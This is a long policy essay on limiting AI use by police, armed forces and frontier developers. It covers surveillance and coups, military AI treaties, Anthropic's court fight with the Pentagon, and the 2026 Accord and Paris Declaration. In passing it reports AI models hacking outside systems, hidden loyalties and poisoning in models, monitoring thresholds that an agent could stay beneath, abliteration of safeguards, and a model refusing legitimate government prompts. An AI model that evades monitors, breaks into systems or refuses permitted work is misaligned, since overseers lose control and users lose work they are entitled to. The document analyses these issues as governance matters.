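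The more officers an illegal order needs, the more likely it is that at least one will expose it. If an order needs 50 officers and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does so is 92%. If AI reduces the number to five, the chance falls to 23%. In reality, officers influence one another, and many police forces have carried out terrible orders with few refusals. An AI system that reliably refused illegal orders could be a better safeguard than such officers, so the danger depends on whose orders the system follows.

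AI already does much of the work of surveillance. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, roughly one for every 180 residents. In a trial in Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police scanned almost half a million people with fixed cameras that staff monitored remotely. But officers still had to stop and arrest suspects in the street, and officers can refuse an order to arrest peaceful protesters. Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with future AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning. They consider heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects the most likely coup plotters, but any of these would need the help of the police or a way to do without it.

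To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and give several independent groups access to their best models. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier developers more closely and buy critical systems from several independent providers. Buying police systems from several providers would fail as a safeguard if they had all built their products on the same model, because one hidden loyalty could then affect them all. A government already planning to seize power would ignore its own principles, so legislatures and courts would need their own access and powers of inspection before such planning began.

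### The case for capable police

Criminals use AI as well. In 2024 fraudsters in Hong Kong used fake video of senior colleagues to persuade an employee of Arup, an engineering firm, to transfer about $25 million. In February 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced 25 arrests in an operation against a group that distributed AI-generated images of child abuse. Criminals can also download models that are good at attacking computer networks, and police barred from using comparable tools would struggle to investigate such crimes. An officer who spends ten seconds on each of 100,000 messages from a seized phone needs about seven working weeks to read them all, while a model could sort them within hours.

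Facial recognition also helps to catch people. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits the Croydon cameras with 173 arrests in about six months, including suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. It adds that crime in the area fell 10.5% from the previous year, but without a comparison with similar areas, this does not show that the cameras caused the fall. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the police claimed "just one false alert" but had not released the full evaluation, so nobody outside the police could check the claim. Gikay (2026), an academic at Brunel University, told the Home Office that both live and retrospective systems had proved effective at finding suspects. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that forces made more than 250,000 retrospective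 searches in 2024 and that the police inspectorate has urged them to "fully exploit" such searches.

These benefits are a good reason to give police the tools, but a weak reason to exempt them from checks. Spending five minutes reviewing each of New York's 26,000 searches would take a supervisor about 2,170 hours a year, little more than one full-time job. Live cameras also do little against most online fraud, so the threat from criminals who use AI is mainly a reason to give investigators better tools for analysing evidence.

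### What police could promise, and who could check

A police force can make credible promises about actions that leave a record. For example, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), a UK government dataset, lists a three-day operation at the port of Holyhead with one camera and a watchlist of 1,942 people. The system scanned 2,038 faces and produced no alerts. Anyone can use such records to question whether an operation was worthwhile, but only an inspector with access to the watchlist could judge whether the right people were on it.

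| Promise | Who outside the force could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No arrest on an AI match alone | Courts and defence lawyers | Lawyers must know that police used AI |
| A supervisor approves every match | An inspectorate or city auditor, from a sample of logs | Officers may leave searches out of the log |
| No access for outside agencies | An auditor who has the supplier's access records | The data may already have been copied |
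| Disclosure of AI-written reports | Courts, by comparing the first draft with the final report | An officer may use a private account |
| No secret use of a downloaded model | Inspectors with access to police computers, and whistleblowers | Inspectors may not find every copy |

Auditors could find a widespread failure by reading only a few logs. If a third of all searches skipped a required review, a random sample of ten would include at least one such search 98% of the time (1 − (2/3)^10). Showing that police are not doing something is much harder. Sampson (2026) argues in *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards* that as police become able to do more with biometric technology, they will need to give the public more assurance about what they are not doing with it.

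That assurance has to come from a body that can inspect police systems and act on what it finds. In Britain, five bodies share the oversight of police facial recognition, and one of the commissioner's two roles was vacant for almost a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. In November 2026 the government said it would create a single independent watchdog, which could ask a court to stop a force from using a technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the new body will monitor compliance and enforce standards for "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies". Unless the law defines "similar technologies" broadly, the watchdog could have no right to inspect a language model that a force runs on its own servers.

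## Armed forces

Armies can run the same models as the police, but police watchdogs, data protection regulators and city auditors have almost no authority over armies. An army cannot join a treaty because it is part of a state, and a general's promise lasts only until the government orders something else. Under the laws of war, the state is responsible for what its soldiers do. Foreign courts can rarely intervene, because states are immune from most lawsuits in one another's courts. Only a state can therefore put lasting limits on its army's AI, through orders, domestic law and the treaties it joins. Rebel groups are an exception. They can also download models, and the laws of war bind them, but they cannot join the treaties.

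### Why civilian AI law leaves armies out

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers contractors as well as soldiers. Member states never gave the EU power over their national security, and the Act's preamble adds that international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force.

If the French army adapts Kimi K3.1 Pro to rank possible targets, the Act does not apply. If the army then lends the system to the Lyon police to rank suspects, the police must follow the Act. A company that sells one system to both hospitals and armies must also meet the Act's requirements, although the army's own use is exempt. The exemption also covers national security, which is a much wider category than war. An intelligence agency that scanned faces at the Lyon railway station to protect national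 security could avoid the limits that bind the police there.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI has a similar gap. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. Those activities are still supposed to respect human rights law and democratic institutions, but the convention's own oversight rules do not apply to them. Probably few governments would have accepted either text without such an exemption. Military AI therefore falls under the laws of war, most of which predate it, and a few newer instruments, nearly all of them voluntary.

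### Declarations, summits and resolutions

The United States led the drafting of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023). Under it, states should review whether their military AI is lawful, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their lives and be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. States should also train users well enough to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. Endorsing states agree to announce their commitment and release "appropriate information" about how they are carrying it out.

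Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. It is not binding, and it provides for no outside checks. Under the declaration, each system's data and design should be open to audit, but only by the state's own defence staff. Each system should also have "explicit, well-defined uses". This requirement suits a missile-defence radar better than a language model, which can both write supply orders and plan cyberattacks.

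China and then the United States, the two leading AI powers, stopped endorsing the documents produced by the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea began. Both powers endorsed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. About 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed the plan from the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the United States and China both declined to endorse a list of 20 principles. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine.

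The Spanish text affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, called for testing, training and clear chains of command, and encouraged states to share information about their oversight where security allowed. It would not have stopped either country from building any particular weapon, so a binding treaty would presumably be harder for them to accept.

UN General Assembly resolutions on these subjects attract far more support because they are not binding. In December 2023 the Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a resolution on autonomous weapons that asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. A year later it voted 159 to 2 to affirm that international law applies to military AI at every stage of a system's life. But the United States, which had voted for the 2023 resolution, voted with Russia against another on autonomous weapons in 2025.

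### The talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Since 2014 its parties have discussed autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. A new protocol on them would bind every state that accepted it.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a seven-country group, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to them. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons,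 and the United States preferred voluntary norms.

The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By the early hours of Saturday, its supporters had settled for negotiating an "instrument" of undecided legal force that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 a.m. both were gone from the text.

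The conference instead told a group of government experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The group's previous task was only to formulate elements of an instrument. States will decide later whether the instrument should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the decision a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Russia and the United States can still veto whatever the experts produce.

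Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Governments negotiated treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 that way. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since decided to leave the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure to leave if they had to give up weapons that their most likely enemies kept.

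### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

If governments will not limit how their armies use AI, the companies that supply it might try to. Anthropic tried in a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used special versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms for the military became looser than its commercial ones, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these terms at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July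 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon demanded a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave. He also argued that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

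Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

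Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The formal designation followed on 3 March, with a four-page justification in which an official warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The next day, the same official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

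**The California ruling.** The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. The law she applied defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that this means covert acts, and that openly insisting on contract terms does not qualify.

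The technical evidence also undermined the Pentagon's case. Once Claude was running on military systems, Anthropic could not read prompts, change the model or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each new version before using it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version, but Lin found no reason to suspect this. The government also conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

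**The appeals ruling.** In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate exclusion, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, while the case continued. The court compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" with judges managing military purchases during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

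On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

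Both rulings stand because they concern different laws, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. It argued that companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands if the ruling stood, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words suggest a different meaning. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it because it has reversed pro-government panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

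### What a supplier can enforce against an army

Anthropic's two prohibitions existed only in a contract. Claude Gov kept risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not see them, so it could have learned of a breach only if someone reported it. Training gives a supplier stronger control, because a model trained to refuse a use will often refuse it even when the supplier cannot see the request. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The appeals court's majority treated the possibility of such refusals as a legitimate reason to exclude the supplier. The Pentagon had tolerated restrictions that Anthropic could not enforce, but it would have considered Claude a security risk if the restrictions had worked.

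Refusing was also expensive. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures, if reinstated, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the most it could have earned from the July agreement. Because OpenAI was ready to supply the Pentagon, Anthropic's refusal kept Claude from being used for the two purposes but didn't stop the military from pursuing them with another model. Stopping the military would require every capable supplier to refuse and no good enough model to be available for it to download.

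The Pentagon reasonably objected to giving a company this power, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. According to the Pentagon, Anthropic's leaders proposed in December 2025 that officers could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. That might work for planning a surveillance programme, but not for shooting down a missile. Yet the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, so Congress could settle the dispute by making the two uses unlawful. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, including one it had downloaded.

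### Whether arms control needs equal powers

A law limiting the American army would not bind its rivals, and Congress may be unwilling to limit the army unless its rivals are limited too. Some people doubt that a treaty could bind them either. Mahmood (2026) notes in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that the White House Accord of September 2026 does not cover weapons, and argues that successful arms control has regulated power between equals. On this view, two rivals agree to limit an important weapon only if they are about equally strong, or if one concludes that it would lose a race and should settle for second place. The strongest support for this view comes from nuclear treaties that gave Washington and Moscow identical limits.

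| Agreement | Balance between the parties | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | The United States and Britain could outbuild Japan | Battleship tonnage in a ratio of 5:5:3 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | About 28,000 American warheads to 4,000 Soviet ones | No nuclear tests except underground |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Roughly equal nuclear forces | Equal caps on missile defences |
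| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Roughly equal overall, but more Soviet missiles of this type | None on either side; the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846 |
| New START, 2010 | Equal nuclear forces, but an American economy ten times Russia's | 1,550 deployed warheads each |

New START shows that the parties need to be equal only in the weapon they are limiting. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty fits the argument well, because the United States left it in 2002, when Russia was far weaker than the Soviet Union had been. The naval treaty also fits, at least for Japan, which accepted a smaller fleet because it could not afford a building race with the United States. But the United States made a concession too, scrapping most of the battleships it was building, which would have given it the world's strongest fleet. Japan announced in 1934 that it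 was leaving the treaty. An unequal agreement may last only as long as the weaker side expects to lose a race.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty is the clearest counterexample to the parity argument in the table. The United States had about seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, yet both accepted the same restriction. The restriction was easier to accept because both could keep testing underground and the American lead survived. Unequal rivals can therefore agree on rules that leave the balance of power roughly as it was. Equality is also not enough to make an agreement hold. The two superpowers were comparably strong when they signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, but the convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme afterwards. The parity argument is most convincing for agreements that cap each side's total strength in a weapon.

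For AI, such a cap would require both sides to know who is ahead, and by how much. Mahmood cites estimates that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months, and that China produces only about 4% as much AI computing power as the United States. Some American policymakers want to extend the lead to two years before negotiating, so that China accepts a deal for fear of a worse one later. Japan's decision in 1922 suggests this could work. But the United States would then have less reason to limit itself, and China would have a reason to leave the agreement as soon as it caught up. A two-year lead would also be hard to keep while Chinese developers can train on American models' answers.

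Parity matters less if both governments fear the technology itself. Mahmood reports that China's spy chief has called AI a serious threat to Communist Party rule. A government that expects to lose control of a system has a reason to stop building it, even if a rival is ahead. But the rival's progress may still frighten it into continuing.

### Why inspectors would struggle

New START allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year, and satellites could count missile silos between visits. An inspector can learn much less from looking at military AI. Two identical drones may differ only in their software, with one waiting for an operator's command and the other choosing its own targets. An army could load the permitted software before an inspection and replace it afterwards. A model is also easy to hide. Kimi K3.1 Pro, at three terabytes, would take 40 minutes to copy over a connection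 of ten gigabits per second.

Investigators can sometimes tell from a recovered drone's hardware that no human could have controlled it after launch, because it has no communications link. The presence of a link proves little, since the operator may not have used it.

A promise that a person will approve every attack is hard to check even with full records. Suppose software proposes 200 targets an hour, split evenly among five officers, who approve them all. Each officer has 90 seconds per target. An hour's log would show 200 human decisions, but an inspector could not tell from it whether the officers had examined the evidence or only pressed a button.

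Even an army that keeps its promises has reasons to refuse inspections. If Russia learned what kind of camouflage defeated a French targeting model, it could use that camouflage to hide its tanks. The model's training data might also reveal what French spies had photographed. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts even though Anthropic had top-secret clearance, and a foreign inspector would expect to see even less.

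Armies and civilians also use the same models, so inspectors who find one in a defence ministry learn little about how the ministry uses it. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of the US government. The same model could summarise a court filing or help plan a cyberattack. A treaty that banned the model would also stop harmless work. Inspectors would have to read the prompts to enforce a ban on the attack alone. General inspection methods, such as monitoring data centres, can show how much computing power a state has but not whether the state is using it to choose targets.

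### Promises that are easier to keep

A government is more likely to keep a promise that protects its own control. No leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war without permission, so leaders give up little by promising to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. The United States, Britain and France made this promise in 2022. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, when their governments could agree on few other limits on AI. Together these statements cover four of the nine nuclear-armed states. An early version of the American-led declaration on military AI included the same commitment for all endorsers, but the final version left it out.

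Outsiders cannot inspect nuclear command systems to confirm that a state is keeping its promise to leave launch decisions to humans. They can compare the promise with published doctrine and reasonably assume that a leader would dislike giving up the power to decide. But the promise would still allow a president who trusted a mistaken AI warning to order a launch. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A stronger promise would require a second warning from sensors that do not depend on the same software, which each state could test in its own exercises.

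A hotline for incidents is easier to check. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between their leaders had taken hours. Operators have tested it every hour since, so each side knows whether it works. A similar line for AI incidents would let a government say within minutes that a fault had sent its autonomous boat across a border. The other government might not believe the message but would have a reason to wait before firing.

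The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed in 1972 on how their warships should behave near each other, with yearly meetings to review incidents. Navies could extend such rules to autonomous vessels by setting minimum distances, which radar can measure without anyone inspecting the software. These agreements do not require equal strength, because neither side gives up a weapon, but each side must be willing to talk when the other calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

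## What the agreements signed so far require, and of whom

The military declarations are not binding and cover only one kind of holder. Governments and companies have also made promises to one another about civilian AI in three broader texts. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Paris Declaration, both from autumn 2026, are voluntary and deal mainly with frontier developers. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty and deals mainly with public bodies that use AI.

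### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025, stating the level at which it would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The signatories included a Chinese developer, Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), whereas neither of the 2026 declarations covers one.

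Several companies missed the deadline and xAI had only a draft ready, but they faced no penalty. California later passed the 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which legally requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it.

### The White House Accord

President Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. Some reports list xAI as SpaceX, its parent company. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here is just Trump's preferred name for AI. The term usually means AI far more capable than any human.

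The Accord has one page of text and one of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four "layers" of controls. First, a company must monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works, as does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards.

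The auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer sets its monitoring to flag an agent only after the agent has contacted 100 outside computers. If the alarm reliably sounds at 100, the controls are operating as intended, even though the agent could have broken into 99 computers before the alarm sounded. The Accord has no common minimum for the controls and, unlike the Seoul commitments, no level of risk at which a company must stop.

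The board committee matters because executives can ignore an internal team. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A committee of directors could overrule those executives. Such a committee would have less power at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors.

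The Accord contains no dates, but the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

A company that breaks its promise faces no stated consequence. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could pursue a developer that advertised an audit it had never commissioned. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and left out the FTC.

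The Accord imposes duties only on its six corporate signatories. Microsoft and Amazon, which run other companies' models for customers, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. A hospital that pays to use Claude has no obligations under the Accord and no right under it to read the auditor's report.

### The Paris Declaration

French president Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Declaration on 9 November 2026. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Declaration and the Accord.

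Press reports gave other totals. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. That count leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adds Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. The article cites the French presidency's page of 9 November, and the Dutch government published its list a day later. The most likely explanation is that the three missing governments joined too late for the first list, though that would not explain why Sakana AI is absent from the second.

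The Declaration's signatories affirm the responsibility of "all actors in the AI ecosystem, based on their role". On that principle, a bank, a police force and a cloud company would each have their own duties, but the Declaration sets out separate duties for only two roles, policy makers and developers of frontier models. Some signatories hardly fit either role. Hugging Face mainly hosts other developers' models, and Synthesia sells software for making videos with artificial presenters. Both share the general promises but have no duties specific to hosting a model or selling a product built on one.

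Frontier developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also commit to having a way to shut down models, including during training and internal use, but only models "within their control", which excludes every downloaded copy.

A separate clause of the Declaration covers open-weight models, which anyone can download. In it, developers "acknowledge" the risk of people removing safeguards, including by "abliteration", which means editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. They also acknowledge the importance of addressing this risk while keeping the benefits of open-weight models. The clause does not commit them to any particular step, such as testing, before releasing a model, how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

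Governments commit to giving whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting serious risks without retaliation. They only "recognize the need" for liability laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. The United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The whistleblower commitment therefore gives no new protection to an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco, who must rely on American law.

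All the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They are more cautious about reporting serious incidents to one another, saying only that they "recognize the value" of better arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

The clause on standards has the firmest wording. Signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that the competent national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. But developers promise to support outside evaluation of their own models only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The Declaration also does not specify which authority is competent for a model that a company trains in California and sells in Finland. If it is the one in the developer's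 home country, the clause adds little to what Anthropic and OpenAI must do, because the US government has set no binding federal standard for frontier models.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. It opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025, but China has not signed.

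The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. No signatory had ratified it by September 2025, a year after the signing ceremony. The Biden administration signed it for the United States, but the Trump administration opposes AI regulation, so the United States is unlikely to ratify it for now.

The convention places duties on states, which must pass them on through *national implementation*, meaning domestic law that binds companies and agencies. A party must ensure that its public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI consistently with human rights. It must also require risk assessments, give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights, and consider banning uses incompatible with those rights.

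States have more freedom over companies that act on their own account. During the negotiations, the United States wanted to leave these companies out unless a state chose to include them, while the European Commission wanted to cover them fully. Under the compromise in Article 3, every party must address the risks from private companies, but it may choose whether to apply the convention's obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". Each party declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it later.

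Suppose two countries ratify the convention, and an employer in each uses software that rejects job applicants because of their ethnicity. The first country has applied the convention's obligations to companies, so the employer must keep records that let a rejected applicant contest the decision. The second relies instead on its existing discrimination law, under which an applicant may never learn that software was involved. Both governments could claim to be complying. The EU plans to implement the convention mainly through its AI Act, so ratification would add little to the duties that the insurer and the police in Lyon already face.

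Besides its exclusions for defence and national security, the convention exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. It therefore covers little of the risk that a developer loses control of a model during training, which the Accord's first layer addresses. The Accord does not cover how a welfare office uses a finished model.

| | White House Accord | Paris Declaration | Council of Europe convention |
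|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Six American companies and President Trump | Nine governments and nine companies | More than a dozen states and the EU |
| Duties of frontier developers | Run controls, have an internal team and an outside auditor check them, report to a board committee | Disclose abilities and risks, support outside evaluation where appropriate, be able to shut down models they control | Whatever each state's law requires |
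| Duties of governments | None | Protect whistleblowers; work on clearer liability | Protect rights when public bodies use AI; address the risks from companies |
| Duties of those who use AI | None | A general responsibility with no details | Public bodies must follow national rules; companies' duties depend on the state's choice |
| Deadlines | None in the text; auditors by 31 December 2026 and further steps in January | None | First report within two years of becoming a party |
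| Checking | An auditor that each company hires | National authorities and independent evaluators | National oversight bodies, and reports to a conference of the parties |
| Consequences | None | None | No fines; parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means |

### Why companies cannot simply agree to stop

The two voluntary texts commit developers to tests, audits and disclosure, but not to building or selling less. Self-interest is an obvious reason. Another is competition law, which makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back a product.

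Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, so the companies cannot defend them by showing they had a good reason. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a joint pause could fall into this category because it is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

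Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but a company that fears losing its lead has little reason to stop. If the developers sign a contract to stop together, a court might find that it illegally limits output. A version in which each developer signs separately with the same auditor is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still delay its rivals' products.

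Rivals would trust a pause that had written terms, inspections and penalties for cheating, but a plaintiff could use those same features to prove that the pause was an illegal agreement.

Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient if the agreement addressed a catastrophic risk to people who never bought the product, but a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation. Winning plaintiffs can collect three times their actual damages. If ten million subscribers had each lost $20, the companies would owe $600 million instead of $200 million.

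Publicly calling for a slowdown carries less antitrust risk for developers than signing an agreement to slow down. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself show an agreement, but a signed pause would give a plaintiff direct evidence of one.

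Felstead opposes a general exemption from competition law for AI developers, because the industry is already concentrated and companies could use safety as cover for ordinary collusion. Guidance from regulators would be a milder remedy. The Justice Department and the FTC have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several commenters asked them to protect safety work. The agencies could, for example, state that they would judge safety cooperation under the rule of reason. That would probably be enough for companies that want to share test methods or warn one another about an incident, because neither activity keeps a product off the market.

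Guidance looks too weak to protect a joint pause. It does not bind private plaintiffs, and Felstead points out that state attorneys general can also sue, regardless of what federal officials decide. Even the president's support offers little protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval of oil companies' scheme gave the companies no immunity. Felstead prefers a statute that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a set threshold, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but considers Congress unlikely to pass one soon.

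The Accord carries less legal risk because its signatories promise to check their own controls, and Google does not have to delay anything if Meta has a bad audit. But the signatories' regular meetings on standards could raise that risk if they discussed release dates there.

### Whether voluntary texts are worth having

One argument for voluntary texts is that they can be agreed quickly. The companies signed the Accord about two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Negotiators spent two years on the Council of Europe convention, which is long enough for several generations of AI models. The EU's duties for most high-risk systems will not start until December 2027.

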